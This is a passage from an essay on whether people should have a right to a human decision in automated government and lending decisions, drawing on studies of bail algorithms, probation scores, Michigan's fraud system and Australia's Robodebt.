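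It is harder to show that a human must conduct the hearing. Governments already communicate with people through statutes and printed forms, and few people think that this alone insults them. If the woman disputes a fact, software that can read her answer and change the result gives her much of what the argument requires. If she says that the rule itself is unjust, neither the software nor most benefits officers can change it. She needs a way to reach people who can, such as a member of parliament, an ombudsman or a constitutional court. A human decision in her own case is one possible route, but probably not the most effective.

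Allan's argument applies to more people than Article 25 does. He writes about citizens, but governments also expect foreigners to obey the law, so the same reasoning should protect the asylum seeker.

### Government that people cannot follow

Many critics of automated decisions call them illegitimate. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) objects that these critics have mostly not engaged with what political philosophers mean by the word. Some philosophers think a way of making decisions is legitimate if it produces good results. Others care about the procedure itself, including whether the people affected can understand it and contribute to it. Danaher argues in *The Threat of Algocracy* that both results and procedure matter.

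Danaher uses "algocracy" for government in which algorithms organise the information behind decisions and so limit what people can do in the process. He does not mean it as an insult. His argument follows one by the philosopher David Estlund about rule by experts. If some people know better than others which policies will turn out well, it seems to follow that they should be in charge. Estlund resists this because a government must be able to justify its procedures to people on grounds they can understand, and experts may be unable to provide such grounds. Danaher sees the same temptation with algorithms, and argues as follows:

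1. Legitimate public decision-making must allow people to take part in it and understand it.
2. Growing reliance on algorithms reduces the scope for both.
3. So this reliance threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

He illustrates the second step with Amazon's warehouses, where an algorithm puts each item wherever there is space. The workers know why the company does this and roughly how it works, but they can't find anything without the algorithm. Danaher fears that public administration will come to resemble the warehouse. He thinks taxpayers should not only know that a program picks out likely tax evaders but also be able to examine and criticise the factors it uses, though not every technical detail. Trade secrets, government secrecy and the difficulty of explaining rules that software has learned for itself all make this harder. Programs also interact, so understanding one may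 not explain the result.

Even if all this is right, it gives little support to a right to a human decision. Danaher doubts that human review would solve the problem. A reviewer may not understand the system either, and if she relies on specialists to explain it, the public ends up with the rule by experts that Estlund feared. By the same standard, a simple program that calculates pensions from a published formula does better than an official with wide discretion who does not disclose her reasons.

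Citizens already depend on experts to understand much of the law. Danaher accepts this as a compromise but thinks people should improve on it if they can. He also considers giving everyone a personal AI assistant to explain the systems that govern them. Chatbots have since made such assistants common, and they can be very good at explaining a regulation or an official letter. But Danaher worried that governments and large companies would still hold most of the data and that people would depend on whoever built the assistant, and those worries remain. An assistant also can't explain a score if the agency keeps its method secret.

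In *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, Volkov (2025) disputes the first step of Danaher's argument. He argues that opacity makes government illegitimate only because it leads to violations of what rulers owe the public. Algorithms do not seem to owe the public anything in the relevant sense, so he concludes that critics need a new account of why rule by algorithm would be illegitimate. This would be a serious problem for Danaher if algorithms governed alone. But a ministry that installs an algorithm still owes people reasons, and it is at fault if it chooses a system that makes reasons impossible to give.

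### Cheaper and more concentrated power

A government that automates thousands of decisions may become too powerful even if no single decision wrongs anyone. Suppose an agency spends $500,000 a year investigating benefit fraud. It can investigate 1,000 people if each investigation takes $500 of an official's time, or a million if software does each one for 50 cents.

A right to a human decision would slow the agency down more as more people used it. Say each human decision costs another $500. If 2 percent of the people investigated ask for one, the average cost rises to $10.50 and the agency can investigate about 47,600 people. If 20 percent ask, it can investigate just under 5,000. A legislature that thought 5,000 was the right number could set that limit directly. Cheaper government also isn't always a danger. An agency that could approve benefits for 50 cents each could help people sooner,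 and Huq says the value of such friction depends on what the state is doing.

Automation may also change who holds power. Machine learning needs large amounts of data and computing, so governments and large companies that already have more power than the public are best placed to use it. Huq shares the concern that they could use it to shape people's political preferences or to regulate their lives far more intrusively.

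The law professor Michael Livermore is more worried about what happens inside government. In *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (The Regulatory Review, 2025), he argues that liberal democracies depend on officials who challenge their superiors and are slow to carry out orders they oppose. He uses "algocracy" for systems in which algorithms support institutions that people still run, and "algoarchy" for those in which automation has removed the officials who might resist. In an algoarchy, a few people at the top can use the whole power of the state without persuading anyone.

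Livermore discusses Albania, whose government announced that, to end corruption, an AI avatar would choose the winners of all its supply contracts, worth more than a billion dollars a year. He thinks the plan may be defensible. But contracts can also help communities outside the governing coalition gain some influence, and software built to prevent favouritism may not be able to distinguish this from an official favouring a relative.

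Officials sometimes resist for bad reasons. In the American South, many obstructed school desegregation for years after the Supreme Court ordered it. Software that carried out the ruling at once would have been better for Black pupils, and arguably for democracy. Livermore's argument depends on officials who can resist abuses of power but aren't free to ignore the law whenever they dislike it. Keeping humans in government is necessary for this but not sufficient.

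Livermore argues that resistance also depends on colleagues who can debate and act together, so isolated workers clicking "approve" would not be enough. A right to a human decision could assign a person to each decision and still leave those workers isolated.

### Officials who can question a rule

People who apply the law can also change it. An American judge who finds that an old rule produces unjust results can distinguish the case before her from earlier ones, and if enough judges do the same, the rule may gradually disappear. Crootof (2019), in *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological-Legal Lock-In*, argues that putting rules into software gives them a new kind of permanence. American common law already changes slowly because judges follow precedent, and she fears that combining human judges with AI in the courts would slow it further, until people no longer saw the courts as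 legitimate.

Citron worries that programmers can change a rule by coding it, and this concern applies even to simple laws. Crootof describes an experiment in which groups of programmers wrote software to enforce New York speed limits. One group was told to follow the letter of the law and another to follow its intent. For the same driving, the first group's programs issued an average of 498 tickets and the second group's an average of 1.5. Programmers who followed the letter of the law also disagreed widely with each other. The programmers had to decide how far above the limit a driver could go and whether a few minutes of speeding was one offence or many.

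Crootof had in mind AI that struggled with vague standards and changing social norms. Language models can interpret a phrase such as "cruel and unusual punishment", and their owners can change that interpretation with a new instruction. This weakens the worry that software will freeze the law, but it also means a ministry could change the outcome of every pending case overnight without a vote in parliament or persuading any judge.

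Even very capable models could lock in existing rules. In Posner and Saran's car accident experiment, GPT-5 applied the cap on damages whenever the law called for it, while federal judges often avoided it. When judges repeatedly avoid a rule, they give legislators a reason to reconsider it, which software that always applied the rule would not do.

Huq argues that the law can stay adaptable without a human deciding every case, because a political system can reconsider its rules at other points. For example, a legislature could make each automated rule expire after five years, or publish the cases in which claimants most often objected. Courts could keep human judges for appeals that raise new questions of law. These measures would preserve much of the law's ability to change, though they would probably miss some of the small injustices that only someone handling ordinary cases would notice.

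### Individual rights and public control

Huq thinks it would take "heroic assumptions" to expect individuals to correct an imbalance of power by invoking a right one at a time. He points to fifty years of procedural rights in American criminal justice, during which the state found other ways to get what it wanted. Privacy rights that depend on consent have also disappointed. People value their privacy differently depending on whether someone offers to buy it or asks them to pay to keep it, and they often accept a small reward now for a loss that may be permanent. Huq suggests tackling the concentration of power directly, by breaking it up or sharing out what powerful organisations gain from their data.

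Shany partly agrees. He calls enforcement through individual victims "largely ineffective" against many of AI's harms, because these are dispersed and hard to see.

OQ's case suggests that Huq is somewhat too pessimistic. One woman's complaint about a loan led to a ruling on credit scores that applies throughout the EU. Individual rights can expose a practice that regulators have overlooked, and they give people without political influence a way to force an answer. But the ruling mattered because a court examined how scoring worked and set a rule for everyone. If a bank employee had reconsidered OQ's application, she might have got her loan and SCHUFA could have continued its scoring unchanged.

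The parallel with political participation therefore supports public control over automation much more than an individual right. The UN Human Rights Committee holds that constitutions and laws should settle how a state allocates its powers. That principle is hard to reconcile with a ministry handing decisions to a contractor's software through an ordinary purchase, without public debate. Citizens should at least be able to find out which decisions the state has automated and on what criteria, and to elect people who can reverse the choice.

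Public control can also work against a right to a human decision. Suppose voters, after a full debate, choose to automate housing benefit because they would rather spend the money on homes than on officials. They have exercised their share of public power, and a claimant who insists on a human decision is asking to be exempt from the result. She may still be entitled to one, but she would need a ground that protects individuals from majorities, such as fair hearing or dignity. An appeal to participation would help her only if the system removed something voters need to reverse their choice later, for example if nobody left in government knew how to run the benefit without it.

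## Whether human review makes decisions better

People who ask for a human reviewer usually hope the reviewer will notice a mistake. If reviewers correct more mistakes than they make, that is a practical reason for a right to human review. If they make more, the right needs a justification other than correct outcomes, such as Tasioulas's idea that a judge should answer to the people she judges. Defenders of the right would then have to accept that some people will lose money or freedom because a human was involved.

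### When review adds mistakes

As Huq warns, reviewers can add more errors than they remove. Suppose software refuses 1,000 applications for a benefit, 100 of them wrongly. An official reviews them all and reverses 60 of the wrong refusals, but also 90 of the 900 correct ones. The number of errors rises from 100 to 130. If she had reversed only 45 of the correct refusals, it would have fallen to 85.

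These totals give equal weight to the two kinds of error. Many people would consider a wrongful refusal worse, since someone may lose her home because of it, while a wrongful grant costs the agency a modest sum. If a wrongful refusal counts as twice as bad, even the less careful review is an improvement.

| | Wrongful refusals | Wrongful grants | Total errors | Total if a wrongful refusal counts double |
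|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 100 | 0 | 100 | 200 |
| Review that reverses 90 correct refusals | 40 | 90 | 130 | 170 |
| Review that reverses 45 correct refusals | 40 | 45 | 85 | 125 |

The less careful review breaks even if a wrongful refusal is 1.5 times as bad as a wrongful grant, because 60 corrections then offset 90 new errors exactly. So evidence that reviewers lower accuracy doesn't show that they do harm until someone says how bad each kind of error is. No experiment can settle that. The weights may also favour the software. If it recommends keeping a dangerous defendant in jail and a judge releases him, the cost of her error may be a violent crime. (Whether any such total can answer the 40 people who are still wrongly refused is a separate question.)

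The quality of the software matters as much as the quality of the reviewer. Suppose the less careful official, who corrects 60 percent of wrong refusals and reverses 10 percent of correct ones, moves to an agency where 20 of every 1,000 refusals by the software are wrong. She will correct 12 of those mistakes and add 98 new ones. At an agency where 850 of every 1,000 refusals are wrong, she will correct 510 mistakes and add 15. With the same skill, she makes decisions much worse at the first agency and much better at the second.

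The result also depends on whose cases she reviews. Suppose that, at the original agency, half of the people who were wrongly refused file an appeal, but only a tenth of those who were correctly refused do. She would then correct 30 errors and add 9, leaving 79, fewer than if she had reviewed everyone. Huq doubts that appeals would come so disproportionately from people who were wrongly refused.

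### Judges and officers who depart from a formula

Huq's main example of human discretion doing harm comes from American federal courts. The federal sentencing guidelines are a simple formula that turns facts about the crime and the offender's record into a recommended range of months in prison. They bound judges until 2005, when the Supreme Court made them advisory in *United States v. Booker*. According to Huq, researchers who compared sentences from before and after the change found that differences between judges grew sharply and in some places almost doubled. One researcher estimated that a defendant who happened to get a harsh judge might serve six months longer. Racial disparities also grew, and one researcher found this growth even after accounting for many characteristics of the offenders and their crimes.

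These studies measured consistency, and a formula can be consistent but too harsh. Huq accepts that a difference between judges does not by itself prove that anything is wrong. Still, if two similar offenders get different sentences only because they had different judges, at least one of them has a fair complaint. A bigger problem for the comparison is that *Booker* gave judges more freedom in every case instead of creating a review for people who had evidence that the formula was wrong about them.

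Studies of probation officers come closer to measuring accuracy. An officer can raise or lower the risk level that a scoring tool gives an offender, and researchers can compare both levels with what the offender later did. Huq cites two such studies, from 2016 and 2018, in which officers' changes made the predictions less accurate. He also cites a 2005 meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many studies) of people convicted of sex offences, which found that purely statistical predictions were the most accurate available. He concludes that human review "seems generally to increase net error rates". But changing a score on a hunch is different from correcting it after learning that the conviction on file belongs to somebody else.

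Judges also have aims other than accuracy when they sentence people. Virginia gave its judges a risk tool that would have lengthened young people's sentences if the judges had followed it. According to *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), they often departed from it, which spared young people some of that increase. Young offenders tend to reoffend more, so these departures may have made sentences fit the predictions less well, but many people think youth is a reason for leniency. The same judges sentenced Black defendants more harshly than others with the same score, which is much harder to defend.

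Bail decisions are a cleaner test, because judges are often legally required to consider only whether a defendant will miss court or commit a crime before trial. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied a large American city where judges see an algorithm's recommendation and can override it. If a judge released 70 percent of defendants, for example, the researchers compared her record with what would have happened if the algorithm had released the 70 percent it rated safest, so that a lenient judge would not look worse merely for being lenient. She had jailed some of the people the algorithm would have released, and nobody could observe what they would have done if free. But the court assigns cases to judges more or less at random, so the researchers could estimate how those people would have behaved from similar defendants whom other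 judges had released.

On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of 15 percent. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70 percent chose their overrides no better than chance. The remaining 10 percent, only about six of the 62 judges in the sample, beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

Some algorithms do worse than judges. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed research on risk scores in criminal courts and found mixed results. Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that a machine learning model could cut crime among defendants awaiting trial by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more of them, or jail up to 41.9 percent fewer without increasing crime. But Ben-Michael and colleagues compared judges with the Public Safety Assessment, a simpler score that some American courts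 use, and found that the score would have recommended unnecessary cash bail more often than the judges imposed it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that most tools in use are simpler scores like this one. Huq's claim that machines predict better is therefore true of some systems, but a defendant's court may not use one of them.

### Experiments on people working with AI

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments in which people did a task with help from an AI system. People with AI did better than people alone. But on average they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Statisticians usually call this a small effect. The loss was slightly larger, at 0.27, in tasks where people chose between fixed options, as an official does when she grants or refuses a claim.

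Much depended on whether the person or the AI was better at the task. When the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 standard deviations compared with the AI alone. When the person was better, the combination outperformed the person alone by 0.46 standard deviations. One team of researchers used the same set-up for different tasks, with an AI system that was right 73 percent of the time. People identified fake hotel reviews correctly 55 percent of the time alone and 69 percent with the AI's help, which was still worse than the AI alone. People classified photographs of birds correctly 81 percent of the time alone and 90 percent with the AI's help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to ignore the AI.

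Those experiments mostly predate modern chatbots. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, October 2026) is a new meta-analysis of generative AI, for which AI agents found the studies and extracted the data. It covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. As in the earlier analysis, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. A government deciding whether to add human reviewers to its software needs the second comparison, but only 171 of the results allow it, because most researchers never tested the AI alone.

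*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) is more encouraging. Participants scored 16 to 24 percentage points higher when they worked with an AI system than when they worked alone, and they gained even on questions that the AI could not solve by itself. But in a second dataset that the paper analyses, the AI gave advice with no further exchange, and those teams gained nothing on the questions that the AI got wrong. An official who receives a finished recommendation is in much the same position, although her role is to catch the software's errors.

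These experiments differ from appeals because nobody's livelihood depended on whether a hotel review was fake, and no one told the participants what the AI had missed. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticizes most research on oversight for either using artificial checking tasks like these or being purely conceptual. The experiments are good evidence about officials who look at a score and a file, but weaker evidence about officials who also hear from the claimant.

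### Trusting software too much or too little

One explanation for poor review is automation bias, the habit of accepting a computer's answer instead of looking for other information and thinking it through. Huq (2020) found no strong evidence of it in machine learning. But Green (2021) examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what these policies require, and that the policies do harm by making faulty systems look safe and letting agencies and suppliers avoid blame.

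Later research gives this some support. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to step in when its recommendations were least accurate. Officials may also follow software to protect themselves from blame. The economist Alex Albright studied a change that gave bail judges algorithmic recommendations in only some cases. When the recommendation was lenient, judges made lenient decisions 30 to 40 percent more often in borderline cases. Albright suggests that a judge who releases someone on the algorithm's advice expects less blame if the release goes wrong.

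Judges don't always follow risk scores, however. In the first randomised trial of a risk score in a working court, covering 1,891 cases, judges who saw the score followed its recommendation 70 percent of the time and made about as many errors as judges who didn't see it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi read the research as showing little sign that judges rely too heavily on these tools. In Virginia, the tool's influence faded over time. People can also trust an algorithm too little, especially after seeing it make a mistake, a tendency known as algorithm aversion.

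A reviewer therefore has to know when to disagree, and some reviewers do. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examined an American child welfare hotline where staff used a risk score to help decide which reports of mistreatment to investigate. A technical fault sometimes made the system display the wrong score. The staff did not know about the fault, but they were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. They had the details of each report, so they could notice when a score did not fit.

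### Michigan and Robodebt

Evidence that reviewers make good predictions worse does little to reassure people judged by a very bad system. From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan let an automated system decide unemployment benefit fraud cases. Pasquale cites a 93 percent error rate, which Michigan Public reported in *State review* (2016). That rate comes from a first check, which covered 22,427 of about 53,600 cases, according to the Associated Press (2017).

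The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency later reviewed all the fraud cases that people had not appealed, and published the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). The computer alone had decided 40,195 of them, and the agency reversed 85 percent of those fraud findings. In another 22,589 cases, the program had flagged the case for suspected fraud and passed it to an investigator. The agency reversed 44 percent of those.

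This wasn't an experiment, so human involvement may not be why the error rate was half as high. The cases that went to investigators may have differed from the rest, for example because the evidence was stronger. Even when a member of staff had handled the case, 44 percent of fraud findings were still wrong, nearly 10,000 in total.

The agency gave the reasons for the reversals in an earlier update, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), when it had rechecked about half of the cases with staff involvement. In 72 percent of the reversals, the original finding rested on average wages. Suppose a woman earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a thirteen-week quarter, then loses her job and claims benefits. Averaging her pay over the whole quarter gives $500 a week, so she appears to have hidden wages while claiming. The US Department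 of Labor later disallowed this method. An investigator who applied it would have reached the same false result as the computer. The agency reversed 47.5 percent of the findings overall, but only about 13 percent for reasons other than wage averaging.

Some of the other reversals show what a person could add. In 15 percent of them, the agency contacted the claimant and learned something new. According to the final report, most of the people the agency cleared had received money they weren't entitled to but hadn't meant to cheat. Wage records can show an overpayment, but they provide very little evidence of intent.

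Few people used Michigan's existing right to appeal. The agency counted 4,955 fraud cases from this period that had gone through an appeal, about 7 percent of the total. More generally, judges who heard appeals in the year to September 2016 changed the agency's decision 41 percent of the time, often because they heard facts that the agency had not.

Australia made a very similar mistake on a larger scale with Robodebt. The government averaged people's yearly income from tax records across each fortnight and compared the result with the income they had reported to the welfare agency, so anyone with irregular work could seem to have lied. Staff used to investigate such mismatches, often by asking employers for pay records. Under Robodebt, recipients had to disprove the debt themselves, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. In 2019 the government conceded in court that it could not lawfully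 base a debt on averaging alone, and it later repaid hundreds of millions of dollars. A royal commission, the country's most powerful kind of public inquiry, concluded in 2023 that the scheme had been "neither fair nor legal".

Human review worked for some of the people who pursued it. From 2017, members of an independent tribunal ruled in individual cases that averaging could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal, but it kept using the method on everyone else. This supports Huq's complaint that correcting cases one at a time can leave a faulty system running. But the tribunal had identified the fault more than two years before the government conceded, and a duty to act on its rulings would have spared many people.

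People had chosen to average the income, and staff who averaged it by hand would have been wrong too, so automation alone does not explain why either scheme failed. The claimants needed someone who would look at the payslips and was free to reject the method.

### Time, authority and independent information

The evidence helps to show what "meaningful" review requires, though it is better for some conditions than for others.

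Reviewers need time, but there is little research on how much. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) discusses a decision-support tool called Avola, which officially leaves the final decision to caseworkers. A member of a civil society group pointed out that caseworkers might be short of time, and might have to justify any disagreement with the tool in a written report while quality assurance staff monitored them. These conditions could plausibly turn review into routine approval, but the comment is an observation about what could happen, not a measurement. Clyde (2021), in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability*, adds that an agency with enough staff to review every decision properly would not have needed to automate. However, an agency might automate its approvals and give its staff only the refusals.

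AI can also save reviewers time. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant for people who check whether a creditor has met the legal requirements to win a case that the debtor hasn't contested. With its help, reviewers made 62 percent fewer errors about the balance owed and 48 percent fewer about the debtor's address, and worked roughly a quarter to a third faster. The assistant cited the documents, so reviewers could check its answers against them.

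Authority means that the reviewer can change the result without suffering for it. Strong evidence shows that authority alone is not enough. The probation officers and most of the bail judges could override results but did so badly. The evidence that review fails without authority comes mainly from cases such as Michigan, where changing one result would have meant rejecting the agency's own method. The published figures do not make clear whether investigators there noticed the problem and felt unable to act, or never noticed it. The hotline staff caught wrong scores despite needing a supervisor's approval, so a modest obstacle does not always stop reviewers.

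The best evidence concerns independent information, meaning relevant facts that the software did not have. Angelova and colleagues found that the judges who beat the algorithm used the information it also had much as other judges did, but seemed to differ in how they used everything else. In a survey, the better judges reported giving more weight to mental health, drug use and money when setting bail, while the others reported giving more to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also relied too much on details that predicted little, such as an address in another state, and became harsher after hearing that a different defendant had committed a serious crime. Extra information helped only the few judges who could tell what mattered. Angelova and colleagues call this part of their evidence suggestive, and it comes from a single city.

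Review also becomes harder as software improves. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) tested how well people could spot false matches made by commercial face recognition systems. Even untrained reviewers caught many of them. But when the researchers set the systems to accept only very close matches, the systems made fewer false matches and people found the remaining ones harder to spot, presumably because the two faces looked alike. In such cases, checking where the suspect was that day may help a reviewer more than looking at the photographs again.

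People might review decisions better if they found out when they had been wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found that most of the researchers had never told participants how their decisions turned out. Where they had, people and AI tended to work together somewhat better, and explanations from the AI helped only when participants also got this feedback. The pattern is tentative because the studies also differed in other ways. Benefits officials have less chance than most to learn this way, since an official who wrongly upholds a refusal will usually never hear about it. An agency could provide this feedback by having separate investigators thoroughly check a random sample of refusals, including those that nobody appealed.

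## Whether the right can be universal and inalienable

A right to a human decision could be worth having without being a human right. A human right must belong to everyone, in poor countries as well as rich ones, and must be very hard to lose. Critics suspect that this right reflects the tastes of one generation, that it would devalue more important rights, and that many countries could not afford it. Under EU law, people can also sign away part of it.

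### A right that depends on computers

Huq thinks the wish to deal with a human may be temporary, and that what people find dehumanising today may seem "merely sensible and mundane" to their children. A blunter objection is that nobody could have held a right against automated decisions before computers existed, so the right cannot belong to human beings as such.

The right to a human decision could be universal even if it depends on institutions that have not always existed, since the right to a fair trial depends on such institutions too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on human rights points out that a right that applied throughout history would have to be very abstract, like a right to liberty. People derive more specific rights by combining general moral reasons with facts about their own institutions, problems and resources. The right to a fair trial might follow from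 the principle that nobody should be punished at a ruler's whim, combined with the fact that modern states punish people through courts. Similarly, the right to a human decision might follow from the principle that whoever has power over your life must answer to you, combined with the fact that institutions now exercise such power through software. A farmer in 1700 had the same general claim against his landlord, long before such software existed.

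This reply works only if the general reason is a good one, and some reasons would not last. If people need human decisions because software makes more mistakes than people do, they will stop needing them once it makes fewer. They could still have had the right until then, since a protection can lose its purpose when a threat disappears. But if they need human decisions because only a person can answer for a judgment, as Tasioulas thinks, they will still need them however much the software improves.

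Huq's point about the next generation is strongest against a third reason, that people mind being judged by machines. A defender might reply that people also get used to injustices. Many women once accepted that they could not vote, though they still had a claim to the vote. But people also get used to harmless changes, such as buying train tickets from a machine, so the fact that they might stop minding doesn't show whether they have lost anything. The defender has to name a loss that would matter even to people who never noticed it.

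In *The Right To Be Free From Automation*, the political theorist Ziyaad Bhorat defends a qualified right to human decisions, partly because people become good citizens by practising how to deliberate and decide. If software makes more of the decisions, people get less practice, and those who lose the skill might be the least likely to notice. Bhorat adds that heavy reliance on automation leaves a society vulnerable to power cuts, a familiar problem in South Africa. These are lasting reasons to keep people who know how to make decisions. They give less support to a right for each claimant, because when an official decides someone's benefit claim, the official gets most of the practice.

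### Rights inflation

Concern about rights inflation predates the right to a human decision. The philosopher Maurice Cranston objected to economic and social rights, arguing that they mainly concerned matters such as paid holidays. But according to the encyclopedia, most of these rights protect things as important as food and schooling. Cranston's objection might still apply to a right to a human decision on a loan for a holiday.

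Rights inflation also limits democratic choice. Some philosophers want human rights to set only minimum standards of conduct, so that voters can decide most other questions. A country can have too many lawyers, or too few university places for graduates, without violating anyone's human rights. If a human right covered every automated decision, voters could no longer freely choose how to run a library or a car park.

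The tests that philosophers have proposed for new rights help show how far this one should reach. Michigan's fraud findings and Australia's Robodebt debts would count as a common and serious threat because they put very many people's incomes at risk, while a shop's refusal of a special offer would not. Limiting the right to decisions with significant implications, as Shany does, therefore makes it easier to defend.

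The test that the right burden others no more than necessary is harder to pass, because a right to contest decisions, or to have a lender check that its rule fits you, might protect the same people while burdening others less. A defender would have to show that these alternatives leave something out or that they need a human reviewer to work.

James Griffin thinks practical considerations should also shape human rights, so that a right has clear boundaries without "too many complicated bends". The boundaries of the right to a human decision are complicated, because courts would have to settle which decisions are significant, how much human involvement is enough and when a review is meaningful.

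But Griffin also allows a right to extend a little beyond the interest it protects, as a safety margin. This may be the best practical argument for the right to a human decision. Perhaps only some people need a human reviewer, but nobody can reliably identify them in advance, and a rule that anyone can appeal to a person would be easier to enforce than a rule that the software must be good enough. The argument depends on reviewers helping more often than they do harm. Many do not, and rushed officials without independent information would protect very few people.

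### Reading existing rights more fully

Courts and UN committees could interpret existing human rights more broadly instead of adding new ones. In Shany's examples, they derived from the right to life and the ban on torture a duty not to send people to countries where either would be violated. They also extended equality to sexual orientation and found protection for conscientious objectors in freedom of conscience. Avbelj, in *Human Rights Protection in Algorithmic Society*, expects courts to reinterpret human rights for AI too.

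Basing the right on existing treaties has practical advantages. A new right can take many years to negotiate, and lawyers may dispute its status long afterwards. Campaigning for one can also backfire, because it suggests that existing treaties don't cover the problem. If states then rejected the new right, a government defending its software in court could cite the rejection.

Reinterpreting existing rights does not necessarily prevent rights inflation, however, as Shany's worry about the ever-expanding right to privacy suggests. Continually expanding existing rights may burden governments more than adding one new right and leaving the rest unchanged.

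The approach also does little for people like OQ, because no existing human right clearly entitles a borrower to a human decision from a private lender. Such borrowers would still depend on ordinary legislation.

### Signing the right away

Two of the exceptions in Article 22 of the GDPR, consent and contract, depend on a choice by the person affected. In *The Need for and Feasibility of an International AI Bill of Human Rights*, Shany (2025) finds such exceptions too generous for a full human right. He contrasts them with the treaty articles on free expression and liberty, which do not mention waiver. The African Union's Malabo Convention also does not list consent as an exception to its ban on certain automated decisions.

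A person can decline to use a right without losing it. Someone who stays silent at a public meeting keeps her freedom of expression. Similarly, a woman who lets software decide on her car loan can still ask for a person to decide on her mortgage. An inalienable right allows this choice, but it rules out an agreement in which she permanently gives up her right to a human decision, for instance in the small print of a bank account she opened at eighteen.

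Choices of the first kind also have to be real. Shany notes a growing view that online consent is often a formality, and adds that companies can use AI to manipulate people into giving it. A tenant who has to accept automated screening to be considered for any flat in her city has not really chosen it. The contract exception can apply to her simply because she wants the flat, even if she never agreed to automation.

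Article 22 still gives people the right to human intervention under both exceptions. As written, this is close to the appeal that would satisfy the right Shany proposes. The main difference is that he requires the reconsideration to be meaningful.

Shany thinks software should not decide alone in criminal cases or in life-and-death healthcare decisions, even with the person's free and informed consent, because of the "societal importance" of keeping people closely involved. This reason concerns society, and it can work against the person who holds the right. For example, a defendant might have good evidence that local judges sentence people of his race more harshly than the software would. If he asked for the software, the court could refuse in the name of his own right to a human decision. The refusal may be justified, for example because a community should not condemn anyone without a person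 taking responsibility for it. But then the court is enforcing a duty that the state owes to everybody, and calling that duty the defendant's right is misleading.

The medical exception needs a limit too. Suppose a man has a heart attack in a remote clinic with no doctor, and an AI system recommends a drug that must be given within minutes. A rule that kept the clinic from acting until it reached a doctor could kill him. Shany says that the choices of people who clearly prefer AI should be respected when possible, if there are safeguards. An emergency without a doctor seems a good case for respecting that choice.

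### A parking fine and an asylum claim

Shany would let states restrict the right under the usual limitation test of legality, legitimate aim, necessity and proportionality. He mentions parking tickets and tax rate calculations as decisions that people may reasonably expect a machine to make.

Suppose a city's cameras detect 200,000 parking offences a year, and each fine is $60. Spending ten minutes checking each case would take officials about 33,000 hours, or the working time of 22 people. A by-law allowing software to issue the fines would give the city a legal basis, and keeping the streets clear at a reasonable cost is a legitimate aim. Mistakes would be cheap and easy to reverse. If 5 percent of drivers appealed and each appeal took half an hour, three or four officials could hear them all.

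The city would find it much harder to justify abolishing the appeals. A camera can misread a number plate or miss that a driver had stopped to help an injured cyclist, and the savings from ignoring such drivers would be small. Shany allows reasonable costs and procedural requirements for those who appeal. A $100 fee to contest a $60 fine would be unreasonable, because even a driver certain to win would lose money by appealing unless the city refunded the fee.

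Suppose a government wants software to refuse asylum claims because applicants wait for years. Shortening the wait is a legitimate aim, and parliament could pass a law allowing automated refusals. But the government could save much of the time in other ways, such as letting software approve the strongest claims and organise the evidence in the rest, so automated refusals are probably not necessary. They are also hard to defend as proportionate, because a wrong refusal can send someone back to be tortured or killed, which no later appeal can undo.

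At a minimum, the applicant would need a human appeal before anyone could deport her, with an interpreter and enough time to collect evidence. Even that might not be enough if most applicants were too frightened or badly advised to use it. But human judges are not reliably fair in these cases, as the American asylum study that Tasioulas cites shows. An applicant assigned to an unusually strict judge might well prefer good software, and the government could offer it as a first stage without taking away her access to a person.

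Under Article 22, a statute with suitable safeguards could authorise both the automated fines and the automated refusals. The limitation test distinguishes between them, because the government has to justify each restriction in its own context. Much of what human rights status would add is this burden on the government to prove that it needed to decide without a human, so that an applicant would not have to prove that she needed one.

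A critic could object, probably correctly, that the right will shrink as software improves, because governments will find it easier to show that automation is proportionate. Griffin says human rights should be "resistant to trade-offs, but not too resistant", and a right that never gave way to better software would be hard to defend. But Convention 108+'s version of the test also requires restrictions to respect the essence of fundamental rights. If the essence of this right is appeal to a human in the most serious cases, the government could not remove that appeal merely to save money.

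### Where officials are scarce

A universal right has to be feasible in most countries, including those with few judges and officials. Huq cites the American judge Henry Friendly, who observed that procedures use limited resources, so at some point an extra safeguard takes far more resources than its benefit justifies. A poor country will reach that point sooner than a rich one.

Cost alone doesn't disqualify a right. According to the encyclopedia, people cannot enjoy even freedom of movement without police and courts to protect them, which are expensive. Fair trials are expensive too. The right to a human decision should instead be judged by what a government would have to give up to provide it.

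Suppose ten officials in a poor country handle 30,000 disability benefit claims a year and have 15,000 working hours between them. A careful decision takes two hours, so deciding every claim carefully would take 60,000 hours. If the officials decide every claim anyway, each claimant gets half an hour. If software can safely approve 20,000 of the claims, the officials can spend an hour and a half on each of the other 10,000. The people most at risk of a wrong refusal then get three times as much of an official's time, although most claimants get none.

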